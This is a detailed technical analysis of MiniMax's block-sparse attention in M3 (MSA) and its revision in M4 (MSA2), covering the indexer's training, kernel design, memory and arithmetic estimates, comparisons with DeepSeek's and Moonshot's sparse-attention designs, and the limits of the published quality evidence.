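The first block is often selected because many heads put a large share of their weight on the first token of any text, a pattern called an attention sink. Early versions of MSA forced every token to read the first block and a window of nearby text. Lai and colleagues dropped both rules after finding that the indexer learned to select those blocks anyway, and the local block is now the only one the layer always keeps. They describe long-context retrieval as comparable with and without the forced blocks. The two versions scored almost the same on RULER at 8,000 tokens but 61.5 and 65.8 at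 32,000, so the comparison is less clear than they suggest.

### How the indexer learns without a gradient

Training adjusts each parameter according to how a small change in it would affect the model's error. This fails for the indexer because, if a block's score rises slightly, the layer will usually still select the same 16 blocks and produce the same output. The error in predicting the next token therefore gives the indexer no gradient.

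Lai and colleagues gave the indexer a loss of its own, which trains it to imitate the Main Branch. The Main Branch's attention weights show which of the selected tokens mattered. For each group, the training software averages the weights of the 16 query heads into one distribution, $P$. The softmax of the index scores over the same tokens gives a second distribution, $P^{\text{idx}}$. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, averaged over all $N$ tokens and all $H_{kv}$ groups:

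$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}=\frac{1}{N H_{kv}}\sum_{i}\sum_{r}\sum_{j\in T^{(r)}_i}P^{(r)}_{ij}\,\log\frac{P^{(r)}_{ij}}{P^{\text{idx},(r)}_{ij}}$$

It is zero when the distributions agree and grows when the indexer gives a low score to a token that the Main Branch relies on.

This loss changes only the indexer's two matrices. In a pilot model with ten billion parameters, Lai and colleagues first let it change the rest of the network too. When they gave the loss a large weight, its gradient sometimes spiked and training diverged within a few hundred steps. At smaller weights, training was stable, but scores on short tasks slowly fell. They attribute this to the network simplifying its own attention, because a simple pattern is easier for the indexer to imitate. Blocking the gradient at the indexer's input solved both problems.

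The indexer also needs a warm-up. At the start of training, its selections are nearly random, while the attention it should imitate is changing quickly. Both branches therefore begin with full attention, and the indexer learns from the weights over the whole text. Before they introduced the warm-up, Lai and colleagues had the indexer add its own output to the layer so that the next-token error could train it too. That signal by itself preserved performance on short texts but led to poor retrieval from long ones. With the warm-up, the extra output made no consistent difference, and they removed it.

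After the warm-up, the layer switches to sparse attention and computes the loss over only the selected tokens. If the indexer leaves out an important block, the loss does not include it, so training cannot directly correct the omission. Lai and colleagues checked for this by comparing the indexer's selection with the blocks the Main Branch would have ranked highest. The indexer missed some of those blocks, but the ones it found held most of the attention weight.

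### KV outer, gather Q

A sparse layer does less arithmetic, but it runs faster only if the chip can fetch the selected blocks efficiently. In prefill, the obvious method of loading the 16 blocks for one query at a time is inefficient because many queries select the same blocks, so the chip would load the same data from HBM repeatedly.

MSA's software reverses the order. It goes through the blocks one by one, loads each block, gathers all the queries that selected it and computes their attention to it. MiniMax calls this "KV outer gather Q", because the outer loop runs over blocks of keys and values. Lai and colleagues estimate how much arithmetic each order allows per byte moved to or from HBM, assuming two bytes per number:

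$$\text{queries outside: }\approx G=16\qquad\qquad \text{blocks outside: }\approx\tfrac{2}{3}B_k\approx 85$$

Here $G$ is the number of query heads in a group and $B_k$ is the block size. At 85 operations per byte, the chip spends far less time waiting for memory than at 16.

The new order also makes better use of the chip's matrix units, which here work on tiles of 128 by 128 numbers. One token's queries fill only 16 rows of a tile, one for each head in the group. If the software goes query by query, it can't fill the remaining rows with other tokens' queries, because those generally use different blocks. When it goes block by block, all the gathered queries use the same keys, so queries from eight tokens can fill the tile.

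In return, the software has to put each query's result together from pieces. It processes the query's 16 blocks at different times, while the softmax needs the sum over all of them. For each block $s$ it therefore stores a partial output $o_s$, normalized within the block, and $L_s$, the logarithm of the block's sum of exponentials. A second step merges them:

$$o=\frac{\sum_s e^{L_s}o_s}{\sum_s e^{L_s}}$$

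The result is the same as one softmax over all the selected tokens. Writing and rereading the partial outputs makes up about two-thirds of the remaining memory traffic.

Nearly every query selects the first block, so if a single part of the chip handled it, that part would still be working long after the others had finished. A scheduler therefore splits the queries of any heavily selected block into portions of at most about 4,000 and spreads them across the chip. In its launch post for M3, MiniMax says the whole method is more than four times as fast as two open-source sparse-attention programs, Flash-Sparse-Attention and flash-moba, but does not name the hardware.

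During decoding, each conversation has only one new token, so there are few queries to gather, and the gain comes from reading less of the cache. The developers of vLLM, a widely used serving program, point out that the indexer now has to run for every generated token. They say the aim is to spend no more time choosing which blocks to read than the layer saves by skipping the rest.

### Tests on a 109-billion-parameter model

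Lai and colleagues compared MSA with full attention on a 41-layer mixture-of-experts model with 109 billion parameters, six billion of them active. They trained three versions, each on three trillion tokens of text, images and video. The first used full attention throughout. The second used MSA from the start, apart from a warm-up of 40 billion tokens. The third used full attention for 2.6 trillion tokens, then MSA for the last 400 billion, which included a 40-billion-token warm-up.

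The training losses of full attention and MSA from scratch were almost indistinguishable over the whole run. The test scores were also close:

| Test | Full attention | MSA from scratch | Converted to MSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.8 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 67.7 | 66.6 | 66.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.2 | 77.7 | 73.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 61.0 | 64.0 | 57.9 |
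| RULER, 8K tokens | 79.8 | 84.2 | 77.2 |
| RULER, 32K tokens | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.7 |

The version trained with MSA from scratch scored higher than the full-attention version on most of these tests and on all six video tests. Lai and colleagues suggest that a model trained this way adapts its internal representations to sparse attention. The difference could also be due to chance, since they report one run of each version. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the converted model's loss of 3.1 points there amounts to five problems. The scores rule out a large general loss from MSA, but a loss of one or two points could easily go undetected.

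These tests are mostly too short to put much strain on the selection. At 8,000 tokens, a group reads a quarter of the text. For a harder test, Lai and colleagues trained the converted model on about 140 billion more tokens of long text and tested it at 128,000 tokens, where a group reads 1.6 per cent of the context:

| Test at 128K tokens | Full attention | Converted to MSA |
|---|---|---|
| RULER, overall | 72.0 | 72.1 |
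| RULER, retrieving several needles | 96.6 | 98.9 |
| RULER, following chains of variables | 97.8 | 96.8 |
| RULER, answering questions | 47.8 | 46.8 |
| RULER, finding the most frequent words | 46.4 | 45.0 |
| HELMET, overall | 46.5 | 45.9 |
| HELMET, learning from examples in the context | 70.4 | 72.8 |
| HELMET, ranking and using retrieved documents | 34.6 | 32.5 |

MSA scored higher than full attention on finding needles and slightly lower on tasks that combine information from many places. The drop in counting words is surprisingly small, given that M2's sliding-window hybrid lost 18 points on a similar task at the same length. However, the full-attention model here scored only 46 on counting, while M2's scored 90. A low score has less room to fall, so this result is weak evidence of how much MSA would lower a stronger model's score.

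Two smaller experiments support the design. Lai and colleagues replaced the indexer with a fixed rule that had each token read the first block and a window of recent text, with the same total size. The model became worse at predicting the text of agent tasks. Block size mattered little. With the same number of selected tokens, blocks of 32, 64 and 128 tokens gave RULER scores of 66.1, 65.3 and 64.6 at 32,000 tokens, and the largest blocks did best at 8,000 tokens.

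Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a gap in long-context retrieval remains. They propose closing it with longer sparse training, a better scoring function, or more selected blocks at inference. None of their quality tests goes beyond 128,000 tokens. At a million tokens, a group still reads only 2,048, or 0.2 per cent of the context, and the indexer has to find the right 15 blocks among 7,800, compared with 1,000 at 128,000 tokens.

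There is little public evidence on whether M3 itself handles this. SemiAnalysis, an AI hardware research firm, has collected MiniMax's official scores for the model. They include 49.3 on LOCA-Bench, a long-context test, at 256,000 tokens, but no score at a million. MiniMax guarantees a window of only 512,000 tokens and describes a million as the maximum.

### What the efficiency figures measure

MiniMax has published several figures for the savings from MSA, and they have different baselines:

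| Figure | What it describes | Baseline | Context | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28.4 times less computation | Attention arithmetic per token, calculated | Full attention with the same heads | 1 million | None, a count of operations |
| 14.2 times faster prefill, 7.6 times faster decoding | Measured speed with the heads of the 109-billion-parameter model | Full attention with the same heads | 1 million | NVIDIA H800 |
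| One-twentieth of the computation | "Per-token compute" of M3 | M2 | 1 million | Not stated |
| 9 times faster prefill, 15 times faster decoding | Speed of M3 | M2 | 1 million | Not stated |

The first figure follows from the number of operations that one layer needs to read $N$ tokens:

$$F_{\text{full}}=2H_q d_h N^2,\qquad F_{\text{MSA}}=\underbrace{H_{kv}\,d_{\text{idx}}N^2}_{\text{indexer}}+\underbrace{4H_q d_h N k B_k}_{\text{selected blocks}}$$

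With 64 query heads, four key-value heads, 128 dimensions and $k=16$ blocks of 128 tokens, full attention needs 17.2 billion operations per token at a length of 1,048,576, and MSA needs 0.6 billion, a reduction by a factor of 28.4. The indexer accounts for nearly nine-tenths of MSA's operations because it still compares every token with every earlier one. MSA's total computation therefore still grows with the square of the context length, although VentureBeat described it as "sub-quadratic". With these heads, the quadratic term is 32 times smaller than in full attention, so the saving can never exceed a factor of 32.

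The measured speed-ups are smaller than 28.4 because building the lists of selected blocks, gathering queries and balancing the load all take time, and the memory accesses are less regular. Decoding is also limited by how much data each layer must read. For every earlier token, a full-attention layer with four key-value heads reads eight vectors (four keys and four values), while an MSA layer reads one index key of the same size as each of those vectors. The selected blocks add very little at a million tokens. If all these vectors are stored at the same precision, MSA can be at most eight times as fast, and the measured decoding speed-up of 7.6 is close to that limit.

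The comparisons with M2 are harder to interpret. M2 cannot accept a million tokens, so its speed at that length must come from an artificially extended version of the model. MiniMax's model card and launch post give the results but do not explain how they were obtained. VentureBeat reported the more exact values of 9.7 and 15.6 before the launch and attributed them to early hardware profiling.

MiniMax's figures nearly match a comparison of one MSA layer in M3 with one layer in M2. M2 has eight key-value heads, so each layer reads 16 vectors per earlier token, which limits the gain in decoding to a factor of 16. With M2's 48 query heads, the formulas above give 1/21 of the arithmetic per layer, close to MiniMax's one-twentieth. The figures therefore probably describe attention in the sparse layers.

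The whole model saves less, mainly because M3 still has three layers with full attention. For the millionth token, these three layers need about 98 billion operations, the 57 indexers need 58 billion, and the selected blocks need four billion. The rest of the model needs 46 billion, at two operations per active parameter. The total of 206 billion is 13 per cent of the 1.54 trillion that M2 would need, whereas MiniMax states 5 per cent. By a similar count, M3 reads about 21 GB of cached data for that token, and M2 would read 254 GB, about 12 times as much. The savings are still large, especially as M3 has more than twice as many active parameters as M2.

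### DeepSeek's sparse attention and MoBA

Other developers had already trained models with sparse attention. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA) in 2025, and Moonshot AI, the company behind Kimi, published Mixture of Block Attention (MoBA) in the same year. They differ from MSA in what the layer selects and in the form in which it stores keys and values:

| Design | What a query selects | Basis of the score | Keys and values |
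|---|---|---|---|
| MSA (M3) | 16 blocks of 128 tokens, separately for each GQA group | Best single token in the block | Uncompressed |
| DSA (DeepSeek-V3.2) | 2,048 single tokens, the same for all heads | Each token by itself | One compressed entry per token |
| Compressed Sparse Attention (DeepSeek-V4) | Compressed entries | Each entry by itself | Several tokens merged into one entry |
| MoBA | Whole blocks, usually large | Average key of the block | Uncompressed |

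DSA has an indexer much like MSA's. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) defines each token's score as a weighted sum over several small heads, with negative matches counted as zero. The layer then reads the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens, wherever they are in the context (*IndexCache*, 2026). Each token has a single compressed entry that all the query heads share (*HISA*, 2026), and the layer reads this instead of ordinary keys and values.

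MSA and DSA read about the same number of tokens per selection. DSA can take them from 2,048 different places, while an MSA group can reach only 15 places outside its local block. MSA's selection is coarser, but the chip can read each block in one continuous stretch. MiniMax says in its launch post that MSA divides the context "more precisely" than approaches like DSA and MoBA. That is plausible for MoBA, which uses larger blocks, but hard to reconcile with DSA, which selects individual tokens. Lai and colleagues did not compare MSA's quality with that of either design.

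DeepSeek has since moved towards stronger compression. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes layers that merge the keys and values of several neighbouring tokens into one entry and then select among the merged entries. Merging shrinks the cache, which MSA does not do, but the layer can no longer read the original keys and values of a single distant token.

MoBA, like MSA, reads all the original tokens in the blocks it selects. *Optimizing Mixture of Block Attention* (2025) defines a block's score as the product of the query and the average of the block's keys. Selection takes little compute because the layer compares a query with one vector per block, whereas MSA's indexer compares it with 128. But averaging dilutes a single relevant token, and in the example above it would have led the layer to the wrong block. Unlike MSA, MoBA has no separate loss for selection and relies on the next-token error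 alone.

### How far MSA answers the objections to efficient attention

MSA removes most of the practical problems that counted against linear attention in M2. It keeps an ordinary KV cache, so prefix caching and speculative decoding work much as they do with full attention. vLLM supported both when M3 came out, and in its tests on one set of texts, M3 accepted about 67 per cent of the draft model's guesses. Rounding errors do not build up either, though vLLM's developers were still working on storing M3's cache in 8 bits at launch.

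Converting a finished model to MSA also worked, although MiniMax's earlier attempt with sliding windows had failed. Sun had attributed that failure to the heads that search the whole text. Under MSA, these heads can still reach any block that the indexer selects. The converted 109-billion-parameter model scored within about two points of full attention on the long-context tests.

The evidence on multi-hop reasoning is encouraging but limited. All 60 of M3's layers can search the text with a softmax, so the model can make many lookups in sequence. A chain breaks only if the indexer misses a block that the model needs. In the tests, MSA lost one point on chains of variables and one on question answering. But MiniMax had found that the weakness of its linear-attention hybrid became visible only at a larger scale, and M3 has four times as many parameters as the model in these tests. The company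 has not published a comparison with full attention at M3's size. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* identified the difficulty of measuring such losses as the core problem with efficient attention, and MSA does not make them easier to measure.

MSA also does not shrink the cache. The server has to keep every key and value, because any later token might select any block. According to the MiniMax model card, MSA "dramatically reduces" the memory footprint of attention, but it can reduce only the amount of data the chip reads, not the amount it stores. At 16 bits per number, M3's keys and values take 123 KB per token, and MSA adds 15 KB for the index keys. A million tokens come to about 137 GB. That is little more than half of what M2 would need, but the reduction comes from having four key-value heads instead of eight. A single user with a full window would still occupy almost half the HBM of a Blackwell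 Ultra.

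## December 2026: how M4's attention works

All 68 of M4's layers use MiniMax Sparse Attention 2 (MSA2), a revision of MSA, the block-sparse attention in M3. Nothing in MSA2 comes from the lightning attention of 2025. As in MSA, an indexer scores blocks of earlier tokens, and the Main Branch then runs ordinary softmax attention over the tokens in the selected blocks. The Main Branch reads the original keys and values, not a compressed summary.

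Park's account of the technical report describes four changes. M4 caches less for each token, reads smaller blocks, has a different indexer, and selects the blocks earlier:

| | M3 (MSA) | M4 (MSA2) |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 60, three with full attention | 68, all sparse |
| Query heads per layer | 64 | 128 |
| Key-value heads per layer | 4 | 1 |
| Numbers cached per token and layer | 1,024 | 256 |
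| Blocks read | 16 of 128 tokens, chosen separately for each of four groups | 128 of 16 tokens, the same for all heads |
| Index queries per token | 4 | 16 |
| Index keys | One per token | One per four tokens |
| Where the model selects blocks for layer $n$ | Layer $n$ | Layer $n-2$ |

M4's first four layers have no experts, but they use sparse attention like the other layers. This matters at long contexts, where M3's three full-attention layers account for most of its attention arithmetic.

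### One vector for 128 query heads

In M3, a token stores four keys and four values in every layer, one pair for each group of query heads. Each has 128 numbers, the head dimension that Modular's *msa*, the documentation of another company's software for M3, also gives. That makes 1,024 numbers. In M4, a token stores a single vector of 256 numbers per layer. All 128 query heads use this vector as the token's key, and three-quarters of it also serves as the token's value:

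$$k_j=\big[\,R_j\,p_j\,;\;c_j\,\big],\qquad v_j=c_j$$

Here $p_j$ has 64 numbers, $c_j$ has 192, and $R_j$ is a rotation that depends on the token's position $j$. The output of head $h$ for token $i$ is a weighted sum of these values, $o_{h,i}=\sum_{j\in S_i}w_{h,ij}\,c_j$, with softmax weights as in MSA. The set $S_i$ contains the tokens in the selected blocks and is the same for all heads.

Attention by itself ignores the order of tokens, so most language models encode it with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. In the dot product of a query and a key, only the difference between the two angles remains, so the score depends on how far apart the tokens are.

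Values normally have no rotation. If M4 used all 256 numbers as the value and rotated them, the same word at positions 3 and 300 would add different vectors to the output. Rotating the output back by the angle of the token that is reading can correct this, but MiniMax decided against it because models store intermediate results in 16 or 8 bits, and the rounding errors would end up in the output.

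For example, a rotation by 45 degrees turns the pair (10, 0.1) into (7.00, 7.14). In a common 8-bit format, the numbers between 4 and 8 are half a unit apart, so both become 7. Rotating back gives (9.9, 0), so the 0.1 is lost. Without the rotation, the same format would have stored 10 exactly and 0.1 almost exactly. M4 avoids the problem by rotating only 64 numbers and leaving them out of the value.

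Sharing one vector between the key and the value limits what a token can pass on. The key has to make the token easy to find, while the value has to contain the information to pass on. If the question is where someone was born, a good key marks a passage as being about a birthplace, and a good value contains the town's name. M3 learns separate projections for keys and values, and each token's values total 512 numbers per layer. In M4, the same 192 numbers are the whole value and most of the key for every head. M4 partly makes up for this by using 128 queries of 256 numbers each, compared with M3's 64 queries of 128 numbers each, so its heads can search the same vector for more kinds of information.

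M4's heads must also share one selection of blocks, so a layer can read at most 2,048 different tokens for each new token. In M3, each of the four groups selects its own 2,048 tokens, which raises the limit to 8,192. Nanduru (2026), in *Flash-MSA*, an independent implementation of MSA's training software, expects separate selections to make attention more expressive, because there is some evidence that heads naturally attend to different tokens. In practice M3 reads fewer than 8,192 different tokens, because the selections that Lai and colleagues plotted for MSA overlap in nearby text and the first block.

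### Memory for a million tokens

With 8 bits per number, the vectors of all layers take

$$68\times256\times1\text{ byte}=17{,}408\text{ bytes}$$

or 17.4 KB per token. A million tokens take 17.4 GB.

The index keys take additional memory. Each key has 128 numbers and covers four tokens, so each layer stores 32 numbers per token. Over 68 layers, that adds 2.2 GB for a million tokens at 8 bits per number, or 4.4 GB at 16 bits. With everything stored at 8 bits per number, the total is 19.6 GB, about 14 per cent of the HBM of one Ascend 950DT.

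MiniMax says that M4 needs a quarter of M3's KV cache per token. That is exact for a single layer, where M4 stores 256 numbers instead of 1,024, but M4 has eight more layers, so the whole model's cache shrinks by a factor of 3.5. Storing each number in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the cache again, but M3's cache could be stored that way too.

The whole saving comes from reducing four key-value heads to one. An ordinary MQA layer, with a separate key and value of 128 numbers each, would also store 256 numbers per token. MiniMax uses one vector as both the key and the value, so each can be longer in the same space.

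Other developers have shrunk their caches in different ways. *DeepSeek-V4* describes models that merge the keys and values of neighbouring tokens, and the larger model needs 10 per cent of the cache that DeepSeek-V3.2 needs at a million tokens. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a later model in which several layers share one cache. M4 instead keeps a separate vector for every token in every layer, which takes more space but preserves the details of each token.

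### Smaller blocks

MSA reads 16 blocks of 128 tokens, and MSA2 reads 128 blocks of 16 tokens. Both come to 2,048 tokens, but small blocks are better suited to scattered information. Suppose an answer depends on 40 sentences of about 15 tokens each, all far apart. In M3, each group of heads can reach at most 15 of them, and most of what it reads is the unrelated text around them. The four groups could cover all 40 between them, but no single head could read them all. In M4, every head can read all 40 in the same layer, which takes only 80 of the 128 blocks even if each sentence falls across two.

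MiniMax also had a practical reason for this size. At 8 bits per number, a block of 16 tokens takes 16 × 256 = 4,096 bytes, which is exactly one page on a solid-state drive, where M4 keeps most of its cache.

There is little published evidence that small blocks improve answers. Block size mattered little in Lai and colleagues' tests of MSA, but those tests may understate the benefit of small blocks for M4. When all heads share one selection, the same blocks have to serve every head, so 16 large blocks would be a tight limit.

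Lai and colleagues chose large blocks for M3 mainly for speed. Blocks of 16 tokens would reduce the arithmetic from about 85 operations per byte of memory traffic to 11, according to their formula for M3's prefill software.

M4 can afford small blocks because so many heads share each vector. M3 does 16 operations per byte if the software handles one token at a time, because 16 heads share each key and value. In M4, a vector takes 512 bytes at 16 bits per number, and 128 heads use it:

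$$\frac{128\times2\times(256+192)}{512}=224\text{ operations per byte}$$

The 256 is for comparing with the query, the 192 is for adding up the values, and the 2 stands for one multiplication and one addition. One token's queries also now fill all 128 rows of the tile that the chip's matrix units work on, up from 16 in M3.

In *Why MLA and MTP Fight Each Other*, Yang (2026) derives a general rule for the number of operations per byte when decoding with 16-bit numbers. When query heads share a key and a separate value, this number equals the number of query heads per key-value head. When they share one vector for both, it nearly doubles. M4's figure is 1.75 times its 128 heads, rather than twice, because only three-quarters of the vector serves as the value.

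According to Yang, NVIDIA's H100 needs to perform about 295 operations per byte read from memory to keep its arithmetic units busy, while the H200 needs about 206 and the B200 about 281. A chip spends most of its time waiting for memory at 16 operations per byte, but at 224, memory and arithmetic limit it about equally. A higher figure would bring little gain and leave less spare arithmetic for speculative decoding. Yang makes this criticism of DeepSeek's earlier attention design, but it applies less to M4 because attention over the selected blocks is a small part of the model's total arithmetic.

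Smaller blocks make selection require more computation. At a million tokens, M4 picks the best 128 of 62,500 blocks, whereas each group in M3 picks 16 of about 7,800. Lai and colleagues measured the slowdown in M3's selection program. For a text of 512,000 tokens, the program took 7.9 milliseconds to choose 16 blocks of 128 tokens for every token, and 21.3 milliseconds to choose 32 blocks of 64. M4's blocks are a quarter the size of those 64-token blocks. But M4 makes one selection per token in each layer instead of four, so it ranks only twice as many blocks in total as M3.

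### An indexer with more heads and fewer keys

M4's indexer has to find blocks that will be useful to all 128 heads, which attend to different information. It therefore has 16 query heads, each of which can score the context by a different criterion. Since the layer makes only one selection, it must combine these scores into a single ranking, as DeepSeek's sparse attention does with its small index heads.

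Sixteen heads would make the indexer use a lot of computation and memory, so M4 merges every four consecutive index keys into one. The merged key is a weighted sum, with weights learned in training. This reduces the indexer's arithmetic and cache to a quarter. A block of 16 tokens then has four index keys. The merging affects only the search, because the Main Branch still reads the separate vectors of all 16 tokens.

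The cost is a less precise search. The score of a merged key is the weighted sum of the scores that the four keys would have had separately:

$$q\cdot\sum_{t=1}^{4}a_t\,k_t=\sum_{t=1}^{4}a_t\,(q\cdot k_t)$$

Suppose the four scores are 0.1, 4.0, 0.2 and 0.1. With equal weights, the merged key scores 1.1, so a block in which every token scores 2 would rank higher. With weights that favour the second token (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1), the merged key scores 2.84 and ranks above that block. Learned weights help when some tokens are generally more informative than others, such as a name among function words. But the model computes the merged key before later queries are available, so it cannot adapt the weights to them. MSA avoids this problem by using the highest score of any single token in the block.

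The amount of arithmetic in one layer follows from these dimensions. These figures are a calculation, not a measurement. For the millionth token, the indexer compares 16 queries with 250,000 merged keys of 128 numbers each:

$$16\times250{,}000\times128=512\text{ million multiplications}$$

Attention over the selected tokens takes

$$128\times2{,}048\times(256+192)\approx117\text{ million multiplications}$$

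At a million tokens, the indexer needs more than four times as much arithmetic as the attention itself. The arithmetic for attention is constant above 2,048 tokens, while the indexer's grows with the context, and the two are equal at about 229,000 tokens. The calculation agrees with Park's description of the merging, since without merging the indexer would need 2 billion multiplications, four times as many. The calculation omits the work of combining the 16 scores and ranking the blocks.

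M3's indexer compares each of its four queries with a million separate keys, which also comes to 512 million multiplications. M4 therefore has four times as many index heads as M3 for the same arithmetic. M4's indexer is still faster in decoding, where memory traffic is the bottleneck, because it reads a quarter as much data. At 16 bits per number, the index keys of one layer take 256 MB in M3 and 64 MB in M4.

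For the whole model, the number of operations for the millionth token comes out as follows, with multiplications and additions counted separately:

| Billions of operations | M3 | M4 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers with full attention | 98 | 0 |
| Indexers | 58 | 70 |
| Attention over selected blocks | 4 | 16 |
| Rest of the model | 46 | 132 |
| Total | 206 | 218 |

M4 has almost three times as many active parameters as M3, yet it needs only about 6 per cent more arithmetic at this length. The increase is small because M4 doesn't have M3's three layers with full attention. Within a sparse layer, M4 does slightly more arithmetic than M3. Attention is now about 39 per cent of the total arithmetic, down from 78 per cent.

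The indexers are the part that will limit longer contexts. *Spin* (Fu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general problem of sparse attention. Its method uses scores from earlier decoding steps to predict which blocks matter, rather than scoring the entire cache at every step. It also checks some other blocks at random to keep its record of scores up to date. On most long-context and agent tests, it avoided 30 to 40 per cent of the scoring without losing quality. Output speed in vLLM rose by only 13.9 per cent at most.

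Another way to reduce computation is to run the indexer in fewer layers. In the GLM-5 models, according to *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026), only the first of every four consecutive sparse layers has an indexer, and the other three reuse its selection. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* also reuses selections, and in half of its layers the later indexers search only candidates that an earlier indexer picked. M4 makes a new selection for each layer. If it shared one selection among four layers as GLM-5 does, its indexers would need about 17 billion operations for the millionth token instead of 70 billion. But the four layers would then have to read the same parts of the context, which matters more in M4 because the heads within a layer already share a selection.

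### Selecting blocks two layers early

In M3, a layer selects its blocks and reads them immediately. M4 selects the blocks for layer $n$ while it is still at layer $n-2$. It can then select the blocks, and read any that are on a solid-state drive, while the chip computes the layers in between. The first two layers have no layer two steps before them, so they must get their blocks another way.

Early selection works because a Transformer layer adds its result to a token's state instead of replacing it, so the state two layers earlier is usually similar and often sufficient to judge which parts of the context will matter. Only the list of blocks is based on the older state. Layer $n$ computes the attention weights over those blocks with its own queries.

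*SparDA* (2026) describes a design close to M4's. Each layer has an additional trained projection, the Forecast, which selects the blocks for the next layer, while attention still uses that layer's original query. As in M4, the purpose is to fetch blocks from slower memory during other computation, but SparDA selects only one layer ahead.

The method can fail when selecting the right blocks depends on information the model has only just found. Suppose the question is where someone's father was born, and layer 20 finds the father's name in the context. The name is part of the token's state from layer 21 on. In M3, layer 21 can use it to select the blocks about the father and look up the birthplace immediately. In M4, layer 21 selects blocks for layer 23, so layers 21 and 22 have to use blocks selected before the model found the name. They can look up the birthplace only if those blocks happen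 to contain it.

In the worst case, each further lookup therefore takes three layers instead of one, assuming that the indexer uses the state at the start of layer $n-2$. M4's 68 layers would allow a chain of 23 dependent lookups for one token, while M3's 60 layers allow 60. A chain of 23 is still more than twice as long as the ten softmax layers of MiniMax-Text-01 allowed. A model that reasons step by step also depends less on such chains, since it can write down the father's name first, which makes the name available to later tokens from the first layer on.

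*OasisKV* (2026) explains that when a system fetches blocks in advance and fails to predict one it needs, it must either leave that block out, which reduces accuracy, or fetch it late, which takes time. The simplest predictor uses the previous token's query in place of the current one. With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, this found on average 84 per cent of the 20 most important blocks, though the share varied considerably between layers. According to the same paper, predictors trained together with the model are more accurate. M4's indexer is of this type, but M4 makes no second selection at layer $n$ that could correct the first, so any mistake affects the answer and not the speed.

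Reusing selections, as GLM-5 does, has a similar advantage. *HiSparse* (2026) points out that the first layer's selection determines what the other layers in its group will read, so the server can fetch those tokens several layers in advance without guessing. The fourth layer in such a group reads tokens that the model selected three layers earlier for a different layer. M4's selection is only two layers old and is made for the layer that uses it. If GLM-5 can do without up-to-date selections in most of its layers, M4's shorter delay is unlikely to do serious harm on ordinary tasks.

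### Kernel speed and model speed

MiniMax compared the speed of MSA2 with that of several other designs in a chart. Park gives the figures for MSA2 and for Compressed Sparse Attention (CSA), the attention of DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

| Operations per second, relative to MSA | MSA | CSA (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | MSA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, forward pass | 1 | 3.57 | 3.98 |
| Training, backward pass | 1 | 0.96 | 1.54 |
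| Prefill | 1 | 3.26 | 4.48 |
| Decoding | 1 | 6.30 | 8.00 |

The forward pass computes the model's predictions, and the backward pass computes how each parameter should change. The training figures are for 16-bit numbers, and the other two are for 8-bit numbers.

MiniMax states in its launch post that "prefilling and decoding throughput" increase by 4.48 and 8 times. The chart covers only the attention kernel, the program that computes attention over the blocks once the layer has selected them. It leaves out the indexer and the selection of the best blocks. Park notes that the figures describe the kernel's efficiency and not the speed of the whole model. Most readers will nonetheless understand them as the number of tokens the model processes per second.

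The chart shows how many operations the chip performs per second, with each design using its own heads, but MSA2 has more operations to perform. For one token in one layer, MSA2 needs 117 million multiplications over the selected blocks, while MSA with M3's heads needs 64 × 2,048 × 256, or 34 million. A chip that does eight times as many operations per second on 3.5 times as much work finishes 2.3 times as fast. The same calculation gives a speed-up of about 1.3 for prefill and 1.1 for the forward pass in training. MSA2's backward pass would take more than twice as long as MSA's.

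These estimates assume that the MSA in the chart has the same heads as M3. If they are right, MiniMax used most of the gain in efficiency to give each layer more heads and longer vectors, and the rest to save time. The slower backward pass is less of a drawback than it seems, because attention over the selected blocks is a small share of the training computation. MiniMax also highly values fast generation. It says that reinforcement learning and evaluation, in which the model mostly generates text, take 30 to 40 per cent of its computing power for research and development.

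The large gain in decoding fits the number of operations per byte. MSA performs 16, so the chip is mostly idle until data arrives, while MSA2 performs 224. That allows up to 14 times as many operations per second before memory becomes the limit, and MiniMax measured an eightfold increase. CSA is also fast in decoding for the same reason, since all query heads in DeepSeek-V4 share one entry that serves as both key and value. In the chart, MSA2 performs about 27 per cent more operations per second than CSA in decoding and 37 per cent more in prefill. These figures don't show which of the two models needs less time per token, since the models differ in the number and size of their heads.

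At a million tokens, the part that the kernel figures leave out is the larger one. In decoding, the time depends mainly on how much data a layer has to read. At 16 bits per number, one layer reads the following for the millionth token:

| Data read per layer | M3 | M4 |
|---|---|---|
| Index keys | 256 MB | 64 MB |
| Selected keys and values | 4 MB | 1 MB |
| Total | 260 MB | 65 MB |

Even if attention over the selected blocks took no time, a layer in M3 would still have to read nearly as much data. The improvement at this length comes from the merged index keys, and it is a factor of about four, not eight. At 32,000 tokens, where M3 reads 8 MB of index keys and 4 MB of keys and values, the kernel affects the total more.

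The gain for the whole model is even smaller, because the chip also has to read the weights and compute the experts, and the new attention speeds up neither.

### Evidence on answer quality

Park's description of MSA2 and the passage on it in MiniMax's launch post compare its speed and memory use with MSA's, but neither compares the quality of its answers with that of MSA or full attention. Lai and colleagues did compare the quality of MSA with that of full attention, using models that differed only in their attention. Those results don't carry over to MSA2, because each of the four changes could affect quality.

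Other models provide indirect evidence for some of the changes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, also uses one shared entry as key and value for all heads. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the model scored higher than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on academic long-context tests with a window of a million tokens, so a shared vector is compatible with good results at this scale. Ainslie and colleagues' experiments with MQA also suggest a small loss in quality, though only on short texts. GLM-5 reuses selections, which shows that a large model can work with blocks it selected several layers earlier.

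None of this evidence covers the combination. In M3, if the indexer misses an important block for one group of heads, another group may still select it, so the layer still gets the information. M4 makes a single selection for all 128 heads, based on merged keys and a state that is two layers old. If it misses a block, no head in that layer can attend to it. Later layers can still find the block, and the smaller block size leaves room for more candidates, which may be enough to compensate.

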